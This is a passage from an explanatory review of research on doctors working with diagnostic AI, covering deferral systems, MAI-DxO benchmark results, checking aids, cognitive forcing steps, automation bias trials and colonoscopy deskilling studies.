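A deferral system decides for each case whether the AI or the clinician should answer. Researchers at Google published a medical version, CoDoC, in 2023. It learns at which confidence scores to hand a case to a clinician by comparing the AI's scores on past cases with clinicians' answers and the true diagnoses.

The combined score depends on which cases the system defers to the doctor. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the doctor gets 70 right and the AI gets 80. A system that deferred exactly the 10 cases that only the doctor gets right would score 90. If it deferred 20 cases at random, it would average 78, because the doctor is less accurate than the AI.

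In a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, summarised by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and an AI model together classified images more accurately than either did alone. The model was trained to classify images and to predict how people would classify them. It classified an image when it estimated that it was more likely than the person to be right, and deferred to the person on the rest. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. The task was ordinary image classification, so the result doesn't show how well deferral would work in a clinic.

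In one medical experiment, physical therapists corrected features in an AI's analysis of a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they scored 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. Correcting these features resembles correcting the findings in a concept bottleneck model.

These were two of only three experiments in the 2024 review that assigned separate parts of a task in advance. In the third, people who edited AI summaries produced worse ones than people who wrote their own. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI together again performed better, relative to the better partner alone, when they divided the work (p = 0.031). But the researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they present this as an idea to test in new experiments.

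Deferral also removes the clinician from some decisions. If the AI is confident but wrong, the system does not pass the case to a clinician, so no clinician sees the error. The X-ray model that detected age but reported pneumonia might have given its answers with high confidence. A deferral system trained on true diagnoses could detect this overconfidence, but only if the hospital had collected enough cases in which the model failed.

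### Why a stronger AI leaves less room

Until recently, doctors and language models were fairly evenly matched at diagnosis. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* covered 83 studies, which tested GPT-4 more often than any other model. It found that generative AI was about as accurate as non-expert physicians and 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts.

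Microsoft's results from October 2026 are very different. In its system, MAI-DxO, several AI agents propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the findings like a panel of doctors. 박 (2026) gives the scores in a Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard published cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and internet searches, 22% without |
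| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

Much of the improvement came from the underlying models, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese report. The system performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It should therefore improve as models do.

These are separate scores for the doctors and the AI, but they limit what the two could achieve together. A doctor can add a right diagnosis only when the AI is wrong, so the most a doctor can add is

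share of cases the AI gets wrong × how often the doctor is right in those cases

If the doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's, a doctor who scores 36% overall will also be right in 36% of the cases the AI misses. The real figure is probably lower, because cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. In the data of Zöller and colleagues, physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases but in as few as 30% of the cases a model missed. A similar reduction here would lower the 36% to about 22%.

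| AI alone | Most a doctor could add if errors are unrelated | Most a doctor could add if errors overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 points | 11.0 points |
| 83% | 6.1 points | 3.7 points |
| 95% | 1.8 points | 1.1 points |

A real doctor would also reject some of the AI's right answers. If the AI is right 83% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the doctor's, only the doctor is right in about 6 cases in 100, and only the AI is right in about 53. Suppose the doctor keeps 80% of those 6 right answers, the average rate in the data of Berger and colleagues. That gains about 5 cases over the AI alone. To stay ahead, the doctor would have to accept the AI's answer in at least 91% of the 53 cases where only the AI is right, but people in that data accepted only 34% of such corrections.

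The doctor's accuracy on cases the AI gets wrong therefore matters more than the doctor's overall score. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) examined such failures in a set of 150 primary care cases. All five AI systems ranked a wrong diagnosis first in eight cases, and in seven of those, so did every physician who answered. Eight cases is a very small sample, and some may have had a debatable reference answer, but the results suggest that doctors usually also misdiagnose the cases that several models get wrong.

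A second model was more useful as a check. Doctorina, one of the five systems, was wrong in 27 cases, and at least one of the other models was right in 19 of them. A hospital could therefore compare two models and call a doctor when they disagree, though someone would still have to decide which answer to accept.

*Multimodal Large Language Models Challenge NEJM Image Challenge* found low agreement between models and physicians and concluded that AI could assist doctors by reasoning differently. But low agreement alone does not mean that a doctor can improve on the AI's answers. Claude 3.7, an older model, had the advantage in 15.4 cases for every one in which the physicians did. A doctor who overrode it at every disagreement would have lost far more right answers than they gained.

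Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents rare but extremely harmful errors may be worth keeping involved even if average accuracy falls. For example, a doctor might wrongly reject several harmless suggestions but stop one fatal treatment. To measure this benefit, researchers would have to weight errors by the harm they cause.

### What simulated cases leave out

The doctors in Microsoft's comparison were generalists. 박 notes that hospitals normally send such difficult cases to specialists or teams, and a specialist would probably be right more often when the AI fails. The researchers also restricted the doctors more tightly in the 2025 version of the test, which Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised for denying physicians textbooks and other normal resources. Doctors with references scored higher in the 2026 results, which suggests that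 this mattered, but they were still far behind the AI.

The format also changes the task. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which introduced the test, each case begins with a short summary, and the doctor or AI must ask another model, called the gatekeeper, for further details. This is more realistic than handing over the whole history at once, since choosing the next question is part of diagnosis. But the gatekeeper answers from a written case, so the test leaves out the difficulties of real patients, who may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or look more ill than their test results suggest.

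The gap between AI and doctors was smaller on real hospital records. Smithsonian Magazine describes an experiment using the records of 76 emergency patients, in which an AI was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 50% and 55% for two doctors. But the AI and the doctors still worked from notes that hospital staff had already written.

In a clinic, someone has to gather the information first, and missing information was part of the difficulty in the Nigerian study. A doctor who notices that a patient is confused, or finds a lump that nobody has mentioned, gives the AI information it could not have inferred from the record. Experiments that give the doctor and the AI the same text can't measure this contribution, so the limits calculated above apply only to diagnosis from information that both already have.

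EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients. To test whether doctors and the AI together beat the better of the two, that study would also have to record who collected the information they used.

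## Checking steps, training and the loss of unaided skill

A doctor can improve on a strong AI only by correcting its errors, and in most experiments so far, reading the AI's explanation did little to help doctors do that. Researchers have therefore tried giving clinicians something to check the advice against, making them think before they accept it, and teaching them how AI goes wrong. All three approaches assume that clinicians can still diagnose without the AI, but one study suggests that regular use may weaken that ability.

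### Reference images for checking a chest X-ray

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a display designed to help doctors check an AI's diagnosis. When the AI suggests a diagnosis, the software retrieves four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of it and shows them with the patient's X-ray. If the AI suggests a collapsed lung, the doctor judges whether the patient's X-ray looks like four confirmed cases of collapsed lung. Unlike the stored cases in a prototype model, these images play no part in the AI's calculation.

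The 69 participants were 25 radiologists and 44 physicians from other specialties, such as emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays. Each diagnosed 12 films, choosing from 14 options. Three films came without AI, three with the AI's diagnosis alone, three with the diagnosis and an optional heat map, and three with the diagnosis and reference images. The researchers selected films so that the AI was right on two thirds of them.

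| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right (95% confidence interval) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% (33 to 58) | 24% (10 to 39) |
| Diagnosis only | 64% (51 to 76) | 27% (13 to 42) |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% (52 to 77) | 25% (11 to 39) |
| Diagnosis and reference images | 69% (57 to 81) | 27% (12 to 43) |

Reference images raised accuracy by five percentage points over the diagnosis alone when the AI was right and made no difference when it was wrong. The five-point gain could easily be chance. The article reports an overall accuracy of 70% with reference images, but that figure covers only the films the AI got right. Based on the article's percentages, accuracy across all films works out to about 55% with reference images and 52% with the diagnosis alone.

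Solomon and colleagues write both that physicians fell back on their own expertise when the AI was wrong and that physicians trust AI too much. We can't tell from the scores which claim is right. Physicians without AI were right on only 24% of the films that the AI got wrong, so, as in the skin disease experiment, there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

When the AI was right, physicians with less than 11 years' experience scored about 70% with reference images, and more experienced ones scored about 65%. Radiologists scored about 65% with reference images, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 50% with heat maps, while the other physicians did about equally well with heat maps and reference images. Heat maps may have distracted the radiologists, but each radiologist judged only about two films per display that the AI got right. Across the whole group, the 15-point gap between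 reference images and heat maps amounts to seven or eight answers, and the five-point gap between reference images and the diagnosis alone amounts to two or three.

The researchers think reference images may help unsure doctors most. Among low-confidence answers, about 30% were right with reference images, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with heat maps. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so it may have changed which answers were rated low-confidence. If reference images made some physicians less confident in correct diagnoses, accuracy among low-confidence answers would rise without anyone diagnosing better. Asking for confidence ratings before the images appeared would avoid this problem.

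### Why evidence can be easier to check than an argument

The idea behind the display is still reasonable. Solomon and colleagues cite Fok and Weld (2023), who found that explanations rarely lead a person and an AI to perform better together than either does alone, unless the explanations help the person verify the answer.

Suppose an AI recommends stopping a drug because the patient's potassium is dangerously high, at 6.8 mmol/L. The doctor can check the laboratory record without knowing how the AI works, and if the result was really 4.2, the reason for the advice is wrong. If the AI had instead written that the overall picture suggests drug toxicity, the doctor would have to reassess the whole case to check that.

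A clinician can immediately inspect a spot that AI marks on an image, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests that this difference in effort may explain why AI has improved detection in randomized trials of mammography and colonoscopy but did not improve doctors' reasoning in the trial by Goh and colleagues. The trials did not test this hypothesis.

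An easy check is useful only if it gives different results for right and wrong advice. The software in the X-ray experiment retrieved only examples of the AI's own diagnosis. A doctor shown four examples of tumours may decide that a patient's hazy shadow looks similar enough, even if it looks more like pneumonia. Adding examples of the most likely alternative would let the doctor compare the two diagnoses.

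### Steps that make people think first

Some clinicians may not check at all, even when checking is easy. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and prompts deliberate thought. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, a "diagnostic time-out" and a rule that the doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

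In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied such steps to AI advice. Participants had to either commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the advice to appear, or ask for it. These steps reduced over-reliance significantly compared with showing an explanation. The 199 participants were lay people working on a nutrition task, so the study doesn't show whether the steps would work for doctors.

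However, participants tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them perform better, and later researchers describe the most effective steps as frustrating and cumbersome. A 30-second wait on each of 60 X-rays would also add half an hour to a radiologist's session. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, so such a step might be least useful to a hospital's less reflective staff.

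Researchers have tested one of these steps on doctors, who answered before seeing the AI's advice. In the skin disease and language-model experiments, this did not clearly improve final accuracy. That does not necessarily contradict the 2021 result, because answering first can protect doctors' correct answers from bad advice but also keep them from accepting good corrections, and the two effects can cancel out.

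Forcing people to think also assumes that they erred by thinking too little. A pause will not help a doctor recognise a rare rash they never learned about. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that attempts to reduce bias alone have had inconsistent results.

### AI-trained physicians and planted errors

Training might help where a pause does not. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

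Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, alongside ordinary references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see the recommendations unchanged and 22 to see them with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

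| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with unchanged advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap on the other three was twice as large, about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was presumably even larger among those who did.

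The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap between the groups may come from the help that good advice gave one group, rather than from harm the planted error did to the other. A physician who would have failed a case unaided but got it right with good advice widens the gap, even if the planted error persuaded nobody.

The study also had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out. If untrained physicians would also have lost 14 points, the course had no effect. If they would have lost 28, it halved the loss. To find out, researchers would have to give trained and untrained physicians the same flawed advice.

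The result does show that a hospital cannot rely on such a course alone for protection. These physicians had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output, yet their scores still fell substantially when the model made errors that trained doctors should have been able to find. The health workers in the Nigerian study had received a similar warning and still reported almost no errors. A doctor who knows that a model makes mistakes still needs medical knowledge to identify which of its six answers is wrong.

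### Colonoscopy without AI, before and after its introduction

Doctors who rely on AI every day may get less practice in the skills they need to notice its errors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

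In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI's introduction with those done on AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction. All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

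| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. Advanced adenomas are the kind most likely to become cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

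Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who are used to the AI's markings become less motivated and less focused without them. They add that if AI lowers doctors' performance on the days they work without it, randomized trials that use those days for comparison will exaggerate the benefit of AI.

### What else could explain the fall

The researchers did not randomize the two periods, and other things besides AI changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex cannot correct for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown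 for more than a third of patients.

The researchers also had no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel. If busier doctors worked faster, they would have found fewer adenomas whatever they thought of the AI.

The detection rate on days with AI is a further reason for caution because, at 25.3%, it was also below the rate before AI, although chance could explain that difference after adjustment. Detection could have fallen both with and without AI because patients in the second period had fewer adenomas. It could also have fallen because endoscopists had become less watchful in general, with the AI making up for part of the loss.

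Most of the fall came from a few people. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The two centres with the highest starting rates also had the largest drops. Doctors who do unusually well for three months, partly by luck, tend to do less well in the next three, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large drops.

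### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss of unaided skill. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

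| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting point. For the experienced group, the interval includes a fall of about five points, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill.

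Inexperienced endoscopists would normally improve over a trial that lasted more than a year, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any effect may fade once the AI is gone. The teams also used different measures. The Norwegian one leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, which a doctor who had become less careful might miss first. The number of advanced adenomas in Poland did not change, which fits this explanation.

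*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors who had started with high detection rates and stayed about the same among the others. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomes the result but notes that the study included no beginners and that developers of the AI were among the researchers. The editorial also wrongly states that the fall in detection in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when everyone in that study was highly experienced.

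Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, interpret the Japanese data differently. They argue that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones, because doctors found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers without AI than with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The team argues that growths averaging two centimetres are hard to miss, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. The reply also reports that high-grade adenomas, the next most serious finding, were significantly more common without AI (4.6% against 3.0%), although its counts of 79 and 72 are much closer than those percentages suggest.

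### Practising without the AI

Even if detection really falls, doctors may not be getting worse overall. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues propose that doctors may be reallocating their skill. An endoscopist who counts on the AI to spot growths might spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe when hospitals fail to preserve doctors' ability to work without AI. They recommend regular sessions with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

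In the same exchange of letters, the Polish team describes its study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result. The team suggests that cognitive forcing might help keep doctors alert, and cites a 2023 study by Kunar and Watson, which found that describing a detection aid as fallible helped people find cancers. A warning of this kind takes far less time than a compulsory pause.

Auditing doctors while they work without AI would reveal a decline in unaided detection, but overriding is a different skill. An endoscopist might find fewer growths on days without the AI and still dismiss its false markings as reliably as before. To detect a decline in overriding, a hospital would also have to record how often its doctors reject false markings and find growths the AI has missed, both in the first months of use and a year or two later.
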